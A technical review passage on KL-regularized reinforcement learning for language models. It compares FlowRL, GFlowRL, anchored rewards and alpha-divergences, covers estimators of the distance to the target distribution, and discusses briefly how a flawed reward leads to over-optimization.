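| Method | Average accuracy | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | – |
| PPO | 32.0% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 2.64 |
| FlowRL without importance weights | 26.7% | – |
| FlowRL with random noise as log Z | 36.2% | – |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 3.93 |
| GFlowRL without clipping | 37.0% | – |

Random noise worked as well as the learned estimate of log Z, because log Z serves only as a baseline. The learned estimate also made training unstable, with exploding gradients in 55 of 421 steps. Liu and colleagues report that FlowRL failed to converge on models that use only some of their parameters for each token, while GFlowRL trained such models with up to 235 billion parameters. At that size, GFlowRL averaged 83.4% after 30 training steps, compared with 82.4% for GRPO after 100.

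Implementation details account for much of these gains. FlowRL does worse than GRPO without its importance weights, which correct for slightly outdated samples, and clipping extreme gaps adds almost four points to GFlowRL's score. Both papers compared against standard PPO and GRPO recipes rather than a KL-penalized method aimed at the same target, so their results can't separate the effect of the target from that of the loss.

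The diversity score includes wrong attempts as well as right ones, so a model that fails in many different ways can score well. The problems used to measure diversity came from a competition on which FlowRL's models were right less than a quarter of the time.

### Does the target keep the base model?

Both papers first present a target proportional to exp(r/β) alone, without π₀. In the four-answer example at β = 1, that target would give B and C 20% each, whatever the base model preferred. It would be a poor target for real text, because a page of nonsense ending in a correct answer would be as likely as a clear proof ending in the same answer. The losses that the two papers train on include π₀, and Liu and colleagues prove that, without one adjustment, the loss is zero at p*.

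That adjustment divides the log-ratio between the model and the base model by the length of the answer, to keep long texts from dominating. It also changes the target. If all answers have the same length L, dividing the log-ratio by L has the same effect as dividing β by L. GFlowRL's default β is 1/8 in the notation used here, so for 1,000-token answers the effective β is 1/8,000. With a right-or-wrong reward, the target is then practically the base model with its wrong answers filtered out.

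When lengths vary, equally rewarded texts also no longer keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the base model. By Liu and colleagues' formula, if a correct 1,000-token answer becomes ten times as likely, a correct 2,000-token answer to the same prompt becomes a hundred times as likely. This factor grows exponentially with length, so even modest variation in length could matter, though Liu and colleagues call the distortion mild because lengths vary little in practice.

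### Why GFlowRL credits reverse KL with covering every mode

Liu and colleagues write that minimizing the reverse KL encourages a model to cover all high-reward modes, while Fawkes and Hartford describe the same loss as mode-seeking. The descriptions differ because the papers make different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compare GFlowRL with reward maximization without a penalty, which gives a model no reason to keep several good answers in proportion. Minimizing any divergence from a target with many modes is better in this respect, so the advantage comes from the target rather than from reverse KL in particular. Fawkes and Hartford hold the target fixed and compare divergences when the model doesn't fully match it. In that case, reverse KL drops modes more readily than forward KL, as in the "yes yes" example.

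Zhu and colleagues chose reverse KL because they can sample from the model but not from the target. Khalifa and colleagues' importance weights are one way around this, but these weights add the noise that hurt forward KL in 2023.

### Do moral questions need distribution matching?

A model that matches a distribution seems most useful where several answers are defensible. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with expert-written checklists for grading the reasoning. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using a small judge that imitated GPT-5's grading. The judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on everyday dilemmas and 69% on questions that required reasoning within a particular ethical theory.

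DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that does no distribution matching, did best in every setting, and FlowRL beat GRPO and PPO throughout. On everyday dilemmas, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 before training, 0.53 with GRPO, 0.61 with FlowRL and 0.67 with DAPO. DAPO and GRPO both maximize reward, but the gap between them is larger than the gap between DAPO and FlowRL, which suggests that details of the algorithms mattered more than whether they matched a distribution.

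Zhang and colleagues also mapped 500 high-scoring answers per question by meaning. In the six cases they show, answers to maths problems spread over several clusters, while moral answers gathered around one. They conclude that moral reasoning has fewer distinct good answers than maths, so aiming for a single peak loses little there.

The scores alone can't settle this, because they are averages over single answers. Reward maximization optimizes that average directly, while a more varied model may score lower on it. The clustering is better evidence, but it may reflect the checklists, since an answer that lists every stakeholder and proposes a compromise satisfies many items at once. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. All six sample answers, including FlowRL's two, weighed the same two options and recommended honest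 but constructive criticism and speaking privately with the brand. If the base model already answers this way nearly every time, such answers will also have most of the probability in the tilted target, unless the reward favours something else. Zhang and colleagues tested only one distribution-matching method and call for experiments on more benchmarks.

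## Why tuned models lose diversity: the target or the approximation

Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker can raise a model's chance of solving a problem in one try but lower its chance over many tries, as the studies that Dymetman cites found. Kruszewski and colleagues measured both effects on 200 theorem-proving problems. Their base model had an average chance of 55.3% of solving a problem in one try, and it solved 86.5% of the problems within 256 tries. After training with GRPO and no KL penalty, the figures were 70.0% and 81.0%. The base model caught up with the tuned model at about 16 tries. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, saw a similar loss in mathematics and database queries. Models trained with a reverse-KL penalty, or with none, solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before.

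Tuned models may lose diversity because the target itself is narrow, so that even perfect training would produce a narrow model. In that case, developers should change the reward. Or the target may be varied enough, but training minimizes a divergence that allows the model to drop good answers, in which case they should change the loss.

### A target that is narrow by construction

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the target. Their argument has four steps:

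1. A perfectly trained model is exactly as varied as its target.
2. By the ratio rule, the target multiplies the base model's odds between two answers by exp(reward gap/β).
3. Developers often use a very small β, such as 0.001. A reward gap of 0.1 then multiplies the odds by exp(100), which is more than 10⁴³. When rewards are graded, nearly all the probability goes to the answers with the highest score.
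4. When a checker returns only right or wrong, all correct answers earn the same reward and keep their base-model odds. If one correct answer is a thousand times rarer than another, it stays a thousand times rarer at every β.

The fourth step also holds for a forward-KL penalty.

When one answer has a higher reward and another has a higher base probability, β determines which is more likely. The two tie when β equals the reward gap divided by the log of the ratio of their base probabilities. In the four-answer example, D's reward is 1 higher than B's but its base probability is one-sixth of B's, so they tie at β = 1/log 6, about 0.56. B is more likely above that value and D is more likely below it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated distribution over 100 tokens. It predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

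The number in the third step is less dramatic for long texts than it looks. Two 400-token answers whose base log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.25 nats per token already differ by a factor of exp(100) in base probability, so a reward gap of 0.1 may only cancel an existing difference. The fourth step is exact, but it shows only that the target is as lopsided as the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues still call such a target collapsed, because they count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

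### The anchored reward

Their remedy is to change the reward so that the target meets this definition. They choose a threshold τ for a good answer and, in each batch, pick as the anchor z the good answer with the highest base probability. Answers below the threshold keep their reward. Every answer x at or above it receives

r̄(x) = r(z) + β · (log π₀(z) − log π₀(x))

The second term gives an answer a bonus for being rarer than the anchor under the base model. In the target's formula, this bonus exactly cancels the difference in base probability, so every good answer has the same weight, π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β).

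In the four-answer example with β = 1 and τ = 1, B is the anchor. C's reward rises from 1 to 1.69 and D's from 2 to 2.79. The new target gives B, C and D 28% each and A 17%. D's higher original reward no longer counts, because the method treats all answers at or above the threshold as equally good.

In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and write the choice in a set format. Any valid answer earned a reward of 1. With an ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers in all but one of the runs, across several values of β and random seeds. With the anchored reward, the model gave the two answers about equally often in many runs and still learned the format.

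The second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests with a learned reward model, then used a different reward model to score it on new prompts. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. The last column shows an estimate of how many of ten answers to a prompt were really different.

| Method | Reward on new prompts | Variety of phrasing | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers out of ten |
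|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| Anchored reward, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| Anchored reward, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

The gain in reward on new prompts is clearer than the gain in variety. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version differs clearly from the others in that column. No trained model's outputs were as varied in meaning as the base model's.

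The third test was drug design, in which a model writes molecules as strings of characters and may call a compute-intensive scoring program only 10,000 times. With the anchored reward, the model found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than with the standard method, depending on the task and the score required, though several of these differences were within the spread between seeds. The methods did about equally well on two measures of structural diversity, except on one task where the standard method did better.

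Giving every correct output equal probability suits molecules better than prose. Far more correct texts are clumsy than fluent, so a model that did this would write mostly clumsy ones. Real training probably stops long before this point, since it only adjusts the probabilities of texts the model already writes.

### A sound target and the wrong divergence

Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the filtered base model is the right target. The reward-tilted target approaches the filtered model as β shrinks, and they derive a formula for the remaining difference. For a problem that the base model solves 10% of the time, the targets at β = 0.1 and β = 0 differ by only 0.04% of their total probability.

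This target includes every correct answer that the base model can give, yet trained models lose some of them. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore attribute the missing answers to reverse KL, which only weakly penalizes a model for leaving out answers that the target includes. They add that the reward term increasingly dominates the gradient of reverse KL as β shrinks.

To test this, they held the target fixed and varied the divergence, using the α-divergences. For α between 0 and 1,

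D_α(π_θ‖p*) = (1 − Σ π_θ(x)^α · p*(x)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α))

The α-divergence approaches the forward KL as α approaches 0 and the reverse KL as α approaches 1. At α = 0.5 it is proportional to the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities.

Training uses the pseudo-reward method of Go and colleagues. Each text x scores ρ^(1−α) − 1, up to a constant factor, where ρ is again p*(x)/π_θ(x). Kruszewski and colleagues cap the score at 10 to keep training stable. A wrong answer scores −1 at every α. Before the cap, a correct answer that the model writes 100 times too rarely scores 99 at α = 0, 9 at α = 0.5 and 0.005 at α = 0.999. So near α = 1, all correct answers score about the same, and the method becomes plain reward maximization.

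They also prove a formula that separates accuracy from variety:

D_α(π_θ‖p*) = (1 − a^α)/(α(1 − α)) + a^α · D_α(π_θ⁺‖p*)

Here a is the model's success rate and π_θ⁺ is its distribution over correct answers only. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit unless the model is always right, so accuracy outweighs any loss of variety. In one of the paper's examples, the target splits its probability evenly between two valid answers. Model X gives each valid answer 33% and an invalid answer 34%. Model Y gives one valid answer 89%, the other 1%, and an invalid answer 10%. At α = 0, X is closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.42 against 1.67 for Y. At α = 0.99, Y is closer, with 10.6 against 34.1 for X.

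### The Lean experiment

The experiment used Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs mechanically. The base model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover, and the training set was 10,000 problems known to be solvable. The 200 test problems came from the same source. The table gives part of the results, and its last column counts problems that the base model solved within 256 tries and the trained model did not.

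| Model | One try | 256 tries | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | – |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% | 24 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | – |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | – |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | – |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 16 |

Raising α improved accuracy on a single try but eventually reduced the number of problems solved within 256 tries. The trend is clear across the whole range, but small differences mean little with only 200 problems. Settings of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 solved 84.5%, 86.0% and 81.5% of problems within 256 tries, and these differences are probably noise. The model with α = 0.25 had a net lead of four problems over the base model, with seven gained and three lost. The count of 24 for unpenalized GRPO also looks too high, because the same chart implies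 a success rate of 75.5% within 256 tries, not the reported 81.0%.

The experiment is better evidence that α is a useful control than that reverse KL causes the loss of diversity. GRPO at β = 0 doesn't minimize the reverse KL to any tilted target, and neither do the other unpenalized methods that Kruszewski and colleagues compared. GRPO with β = 0.1 does have such a target, but it lost only three problems and solved slightly more within 256 tries than the base model did. Even this run may not test reverse KL. Shah and colleagues showed that GRPO's usual penalty formula has the gradient of a forward KL to the base model, and the run may have used that formula.

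### What the two sides mean by diversity

Both sides accept the same formula for the target but disagree about whether to call it diverse. Suppose the base model finds one correct proof of a theorem 9% of the time and another 1% of the time. The filtered base model produces them 90% and 10% of the time. For Kruszewski and colleagues, this preserves diversity because both proofs keep their original proportions. For GX-Chen and colleagues, it doesn't, because one proof is still nine times as likely as the other. Their anchored target would give each 50%.

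The choice depends on the use. A chemist searching for new molecules has little reason to keep the base model's habits, but someone who wants readable proofs may value them, since some proofs may be rare because they are awkward.

Neither meaning explains why a trained model solves fewer problems. A target that put all its probability on a single correct proof would still solve the problem on the first try. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of being correct by about 22,000, so if the base model solves a problem once in 256 tries, the target solves it 99% of the time. A model that matched this target would solve roughly 85% of the test problems in one try. The penalized GRPO model solved 60.7%, so it was far from its target.

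Losing these problems is therefore a failure of approximation in a broad sense, but the divergence may not be the cause. Training was short, at about three passes through the data. The test problems also weren't in the training set, so some may have been lost because what the model learned from the training problems suited them badly.

### Does the 1-or-2 collapse follow from the target?

The 1-or-2 task shows more directly whether a model has reached its target, because it has only two correct answers. By the ratio rule, if the base model gave 1 in 80% of its valid answers, a perfectly trained model would too. A run that always gives 1 matches the target only if the base model practically never gives 2.

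GX-Chen and colleagues report that the base model favours 1, but not by how much. Their results still show that at least some runs collapsed further than the target prescribes. Most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, so some ended on 2. The target's ratio is the same for every run, so runs that ended at opposite extremes can't all have reached it.

A weak penalty probably explains much of this. If the model's ratio of 1s to 2s is ten times the target's, the penalty favours 2 by β · log 10. At β = 0.001 this is only 0.0023, while the reward for a valid answer is 1. Random variation between batches can then push the model further toward 1 until 2 disappears from its samples, similar to the narrowing that Huang and colleagues found in repeated training.

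The anchored reward doesn't make this correction stronger, because its bonus is also multiplied by β. It moves the balance point to an even split, so the rarer answer is further from disappearing. Its success on this task therefore shows that imperfect training can preserve both answers when the target is better placed, but not that the old target was itself collapsed.

### Forward KL on problems the model has mastered

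Li and colleagues also blame reverse KL, but they change the penalty toward the base model rather than the divergence from the target. Before training, they sample several answers to each prompt and separate the prompts the base model nearly always gets right from the rest. They then draw one more answer to each of these nearly mastered prompts and use the prompt for the penalty only if that answer is correct. Training applies no penalty on the harder prompts, and on the prompts kept for the penalty it minimizes the forward KL or a Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed from the stored answers.

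With forward KL, this amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers generated by the base model. Li and colleagues call it rehearsal. It doesn't require keeping a copy of the base model in memory during training. They report that, on Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, it beat GRPO whether the models had one attempt or many, and prevented most of the forgetting on tasks outside the training domain.

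This result doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence. The method differs from a standard penalized run in its divergence, the prompts where the penalty applies, and the texts used to compute it. Regular training on old successes may be enough to prevent forgetting. A reverse-KL penalty restricted to the same mastered prompts would be a fairer comparison.

### Matching within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes DMPO, which adds a matching term to GRPO. Within each group of eight answers to a prompt, an answer's target share is proportional to exp(r/τ), with a temperature τ near 1 and no factor for the base model. The model's share is proportional to the exponential of the answer's average log-probability per token. The added loss is the mean squared difference between the two shares. The paper presents this loss as a stable substitute for forward KL,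 whose gradient can explode when the model gives an answer almost no probability.

DMPO was tested on hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. The score compares each solution with a conventional solver's, and invalid solutions count as zero. On problems presented as images, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.1% with DMPO and 38.4% with GRPO. The matching term alone scored 38.5%, about the same as GRPO, so the gain came from combining it with GRPO. DMPO also raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 42.5% to 44.5%.

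This gain probably doesn't come from greater diversity. The model's shares use the average log-probability per token, which divides the effective temperature by the answer's length, as in GFlowRL. For 400-token answers and τ = 1, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer exp(40) times as likely as the other under the target. For graded rewards, this is the kind of narrow target that GX-Chen and colleagues warn about. Consistent with this, the model trained with DMPO had lower entropy than the one trained with GRPO. Li, Li and colleagues interpret the low entropy as "structured diversity", but their main results measure the quality of solutions, not how much they differ.

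### Training without a target

Many of the models that lost diversity were trained with β = 0, including most of the reinforcement learning baselines in the Lean experiment. These models had no KL-defined target that could be too narrow. Sinha and colleagues trace collapse in this case to the expected-reward objective itself.

The Lean results suggest that the details of training matter when a method maximizes reward without a penalty. ReMax and GPG both do this, and they solved 84.5% and 81.0% of the problems within 256 tries, although their success rates in one try differed by only about two points.

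### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training, so that the model first learns to cover many proofs and later to be accurate. If this model ended up with more variety than one trained at a high α from the start, the path of training would affect diversity. If the two ended up the same, the lack of variety would come from the best distribution that the network can represent under that divergence. This comparison would separate two kinds of approximation failure, but it wouldn't test whether the target is too narrow.

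To tell whether the target or the approximation reduces diversity, researchers need a task where they can measure the target's proportions. For theorem proving, they could draw many proofs from the base model, keep those that Lean accepts and group them by the lemmas they use. Each group's share of the accepted proofs estimates its share in the filtered target. If the trained model's accepted proofs have the same shares, it has kept the target's variety in lemma use. The variety scores in the Lean experiment can't show this because they include failed attempts, so a model's score can change just because it fails less often.

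The 1-or-2 task would allow a cleaner test. Researchers would first measure how often the base model's valid answers are 1, say 80%. They would then train with each combination of target (plain or anchored) and divergence (forward or reverse KL), using several seeds and values of β large enough to matter. If plain runs ended near 80% under both divergences, the target would explain any remaining imbalance. If only the reverse-KL runs ended near 0% or 100%, the divergence would be the cause. If runs under both divergences did, the most likely cause would be sampling noise combined with too weak a pull toward the target, and changing the divergence alone would not help.

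## Measuring how close a trained model is to the target

To tell a narrow target from a poor approximation, researchers need to measure how far the trained model is from p*. For any single text x, they can calculate the model's probability π_θ(x) and the target's unnormalized score, P(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β), but they usually can't calculate the normalizing constant Z or draw texts from p*. The reverse and forward KL both contain log Z, and the forward KL also averages over texts from p*.

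### Estimating Z and the divergences

Importance sampling gets around both problems with texts from a sampler q, which can be the base model, the trained model or an older copy of it. Khalifa and colleagues used this procedure for the forward KL and total variation:

1. Draw N texts from q and give each the weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x).
2. Estimate Z as the average weight.
3. Estimate the forward KL by averaging w(x) · log(P(x)/π_θ(x)), dividing by Z and subtracting log Z.
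4. Estimate total variation as half the average of |π_θ(x)/q(x) − w(x)/Z|.

The reverse KL needs texts from the trained model only:

KL(π_θ‖p*) = E_π_θ[log(π_θ(x)/P(x))] + log Z

If q is the base model, the weights are exp(r/β). In the four-answer example at β = 1, twenty draws in the base proportions give exactly the right Z, 2.09, but a batch of ten As, six Bs and four Cs gives 1.86. If q is the trained model, the weights become more equal as the model approaches the target. Khalifa and colleagues therefore kept a running average of Z throughout training, expecting the estimates to improve.

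The logarithm of the estimated Z is too low on average, as in Deng and colleagues' experiments. This makes the estimated reverse KL too low as well, so the model looks closer to the target than it is. When the texts and the estimate of Z come from the same N samples of the trained model, the estimated forward KL equals log N minus the entropy of the weights after rescaling them to sum to one. It therefore cannot exceed log N, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 texts, however far the model is from the target.

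Go and colleagues checked the estimate of Z in a case where they knew its true value. The reward was 1 if a text contained the word "amazing" and 0 otherwise, so Z depends only on β and on how often the base model's texts contain the word. The estimates converged to the true value under all four divergences, and training with the true Z instead of the estimate made no significant difference. This is an easy case because training makes the rare, heavily weighted texts more common. The method becomes unreliable when training makes such texts rarer.

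### A missing answer that the model's own samples can't reveal

Suppose the trained model matches the target's proportions among A, B and C but never produces D. Its probabilities for A, B and C are the target's divided by 0.82, which gives 0.29, 0.47 and 0.24. The weight of A is 0.50/0.29 = 1.72, and B and C have the same weight. A perfect model would also produce equal weights.

| Quantity | Estimate from the model's own samples | True value |
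|---|---|---|
| Z | 1.72 | 2.09 |
| Reverse KL to the target | 0 | 0.19 |
| Forward KL to the target | 0 | infinite |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.18 |

The effective sample size is also at its maximum. But by reverse KL, the model and the untrained base model are both 0.19 nats from the target.

A real language model gives every text some probability, but this barely improves the estimate. If this model produced D once in a million samples, the true forward KL would be about 2 nats. In 99% of batches of 10,000 texts, D would not appear and the estimated reverse KL would be zero. In the other 1%, a single D with a weight of about 370,000 would raise the estimate to about 3.1 nats.

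The error in the reverse KL comes entirely from Z. The average of log(π_θ/P) over the model's texts is −0.54, which is correct, and adding the true log Z of 0.74 gives 0.19. Estimating Z from base-model samples fixes the problem in this example, because the base model produces D once in twenty tries. It fails when the target is far from the base model, because base samples also miss the important texts. A running average helps somewhat because it includes samples from early in training, but their share shrinks as training continues.

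The conditional KL penalty of Huang and colleagues has the same weakness, because they estimate it from the model's own correct answers. If the model drops one correct answer and keeps the others in the same proportions, the estimate is zero.

### Bounding log Z from both sides

We can bracket log Z by averaging the log of the weight over two different distributions:

E_q[log w(x)] = log Z − KL(q‖p*)

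E_p*[log w(x)] = log Z + KL(p*‖q)

Because KL is never negative, the first average is a lower bound on log Z and the second is an upper bound. With the base model as q and β = 1, log w is the reward. The base model's average reward is 0.55 and the target's is 0.94, and log Z, 0.74, lies between them. The gap of 0.39 is the sum of the reverse KL (0.19) and the forward KL (0.20) between the base model and the target. Z cancels out of the gap, so anyone with samples from both distributions can estimate this sum without knowing Z.

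When q is the trained model, the lower bound is the penalized objective J divided by β. Dai and Du point out that minimizing the reverse KL therefore produces an estimate of log Z along with the sampler.

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues tighten both bounds by using K texts at a time. For the lower bound, they take the log of the average weight of K texts from q. For the upper bound, they do the same but replace one of the K texts with an exact sample from the target. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows.

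They also derive a version for sequential Monte Carlo, which repeatedly copies promising partial texts and discards poor ones. At each step they average the weights of the K partial texts, and the product of these averages estimates Z. For the upper bound, one of the K texts is the exact target sample, and the algorithm must keep a copy of its opening at every step. The sum of the two KLs between the procedure's output and the target is at most the gap between the bounds.

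The upper bound can reveal the missing answer, because a wide gap between the bounds shows that something is wrong. If the model gives D once in a million tries, the lower and upper bounds average 0.54 and 2.18 at K = 20, and 0.58 and 1.12 even at K = 10,000.

But the bounds hold only on average. Zhao and colleagues need just one exact target sample to compute an upper bound, and that sample has an 82% chance of not being a D. If it isn't, both bounds come out at 0.54 and falsely appear to agree. With ten independent target samples, the chance that none is a D falls to 14%.

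### Where exact target samples come from

Rejection sampling from the base model gives exact samples from the target when the reward has a known maximum and the target isn't too far from the base model. Zhao and colleagues used it for a target made up of stories that a classifier rates more than 99% likely to be toxic, and getting one sample could take hundreds of thousands of draws.

Their other source of exact samples works when the target is a posterior given some observation. They generate a text from the base model, then generate the observation from that text, which makes the text an exact sample from the posterior for that observation. For example, they generate 25 tokens and treat the last ten as a given ending, so the first 15 are an exact sample of what could come before it. They can't choose the ending in advance, though. For an ordinary reward, the observation is that the text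 passed the coin toss from the Bayesian reading, so generating texts until one passes is rejection sampling.

When neither source is practical, an approximate sampler can be used. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, accept each draw from q with probability min(1, w(x)/M), where the cap M need not exceed every weight. The total variation between the distribution of accepted texts and the target is at most the probability the target gives to texts whose weight is above M. Raising M brings the accepted texts closer to the target, but fewer draws are accepted. In one test they sampled from a Poisson distribution with mean 11 using draws from one with mean 10. Ordinary rejection sampling is impossible here because the weights have no upper limit, but their method accepted a quarter of the draws with a total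 variation below 0.0001. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the same kind of cap to analyze best-of-n.

This method can also miss texts that the sampler never produces. If a sampler never produces D, the true bound can't fall below 0.18, however large M is. But if Z is also estimated from that sampler's texts, the estimated bound falls to zero.

Another option, Markov chain Monte Carlo, edits a text repeatedly, with rules for accepting edits that make the long-run distribution equal the target. Eikema and colleagues object that it offers no practical way to tell when the chain has run long enough. Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* that three text samplers of this type, which use gradients to choose edits, do not converge to their targets in general. In a toy language model with two words, where they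 could work out the exact distribution, a sampler called COLD ended up far from it. Another, MuCoLa, came close at some step sizes but never matched it. The samplers Du and colleagues propose do converge to the target, but the output of any finite run is still approximate.

### What the bounds showed on trained models

Zhao and colleagues used their bounds to measure both KLs for several methods. PPO with the usual KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, and the distributional policy gradient minimizes the forward KL. The third method in the table leaves the base model unchanged and multiplies its next-token probabilities by a learned twist function, which estimates an opening's prospects as in sequential Monte Carlo. In the first two tasks, the target weights the base model's probabilities by a classifier's probability that a text is toxic or is a one-star review, respectively. In the third,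 the model fills in 15 tokens before a given ending. Values are in nats.

| Method | Toxic stories: reverse / forward KL | One-star reviews: reverse / forward KL | Infilling: reverse / forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Learned twist function | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |

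On toxic stories, PPO did best on the divergence it minimizes and worse on the other. On reviews, it did worst on both, although its results varied a lot between runs. On infilling, the distributional policy gradient did best on both, probably because it could train on exact target samples.

A reverse KL of 0.98 nats is not small. A model would have the same reverse KL if it matched the target's relative probabilities on a set of outputs holding 38% of the target's probability and never produced any others.

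The story and infilling tasks used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, and the review task used GPT-2 Medium. The tilts were also mild, equivalent to β = 1 with the log of the classifier's probability as the reward. At β = 0.1, Zhao and colleagues had no exact samples and could show only an example of the output. The two-sided bounds need exact samples, so they may be unavailable for the strong tilts that developers use. For example, Ziegler and colleagues used β values of 0.1 and below for summarization, though with a different reward.

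### The easier case of a right-or-wrong checker

When the target is the filtered base model, Z is just the pass rate, and the base model's correct answers are exact target samples, so

KL(p*‖π_θ) = (average of log(π₀(x)/π_θ(x)) over the base model's correct answers) − log Z

In the Lean experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues, the base model's 256 tries per problem give about 140 exact samples from the target on average, though none for the problems it never solved. The only extra computation is scoring these proofs with the trained model, which is feasible at any size.

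The KL between the trained model and the target can be hard to interpret for long texts, because slight changes of style add up over many tokens even if the model has lost no proof ideas. Grouping proofs by lemma and comparing each group's share under the two distributions avoids this. The KL between these shares is a lower bound on the KL between the full distributions, and it ignores differences in wording within a group.

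Researchers can also measure how close a model is to the best-of-n distribution, because they can sample from that distribution exactly and estimate each answer's probability from the quantile of its reward. This let Sessa and colleagues compare the KL divergence in both directions.

### What the usual stand-ins can show

Most researchers measure quantities that are easier to measure than the distance to p*. The next table compares four models on these quantities. The last model is the earlier mixture that answers like the base model 73% of the time and otherwise gives D.

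| Model | Mean reward | KL from base | Entropy | At least one D in 20 tries | Reverse KL to target | Forward KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Base model | 0.55 | 0 | 1.14 | 64% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Target without D | 0.71 | 0.17 | 1.05 | 0% | 0.19 | infinite |
| Base model with extra D | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.31 | over 99% | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The last model has the same mean reward as the target and almost the same entropy, and it finds D more reliably. Only its KL from the base model shows that it differs from the target, and only if we know that the target's KL from the base model is 0.20.

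**Mean reward** measures whether training moved the model toward better-scoring text. A model with a higher mean reward isn't always closer to the target, since one that always gives D scores 2.00.

**Reward and KL from the base model** are more useful together, because at a fixed β they give J, which ranks models by their reverse KL to the target. In the table, J is 0.61 for the last model and 0.54 for the one without D, so the last model is 0.06 nats closer to the target. A curve of reward against KL can therefore be used to rank methods, but it shows how far the best one is from the target only if it includes the optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues' curve did at small KL values.

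**Entropy** falls when a model narrows, but also when it stops giving varied wrong answers.

**Repetition scores** can measure repetition within a text or across samples. Dist-1 is the share of distinct words within a text, and Self-BLEU measures how much different samples overlap. On Go and colleagues' sentiment task, the model trained on reverse KL had nearly the same Dist-1 as the others (0.87 against 0.88) but a higher Self-BLEU (0.70 against 0.62 to 0.65), so only Self-BLEU clearly showed the narrowing.

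**Success over many tries** depends only on the model's success rate on each problem. It reveals problems the model can no longer solve, but a model that always repeats one correct proof gets a perfect score.

Recent work on larger models relies heavily on these measures. Kruszewski and colleagues report success with one try and with many, the FlowRL and GFlowRL papers report accuracy and a diversity rating, and GX-Chen and colleagues report reward and variety scores. For Gemma-2-9B, Smith and colleagues report how far the trained model is from the base model and how far its averages are from the desired ones.

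Direct estimates of the distance to p* come mostly from much smaller models. Even Go and colleagues tracked only reward and entropy when they scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters. In the work described so far, Gemma-2B is the largest model whose output researchers compared directly with an explicit filtered target. Kim and colleagues did this in their study of guaranteed generation.

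## When the reward is a flawed measure

A model can match p* closely and still be bad if the reward that defines p* is wrong. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, this is correct inference from false evidence. Suppose the grader in the four-answer example gave D the wrong score, and D is really worth 0, like A. The table compares the average score, which training optimizes, with the average true reward.

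| Distribution | Share of D | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Target at β = 1 | 18% | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Target at β = 0.5 | 42% | 1.34 | 0.51 |
| Target at β = 0.25 | 86% | 1.85 | 0.14 |
| Target at β = 1 without D | 0% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

As β falls, the true reward rises to a peak of 0.59 near β = 0.87, only 0.27 nats from the base model. As β falls further, it drops sharply while the average score keeps rising. The table assumes the model matches each target distribution exactly, so better training would not prevent this drop.

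The model in the last row misses its target, with an infinite forward KL from p*. It still has the highest true reward, because the only answer it lost was D, the mistaken one. The usual fixes for a poor match, such as larger samples or a divergence that penalizes missing answers, would bring D back. Developers therefore need to know whether the problem is a poor match or a flawed reward before they try to fix it.

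### Over-optimization of learned rewards

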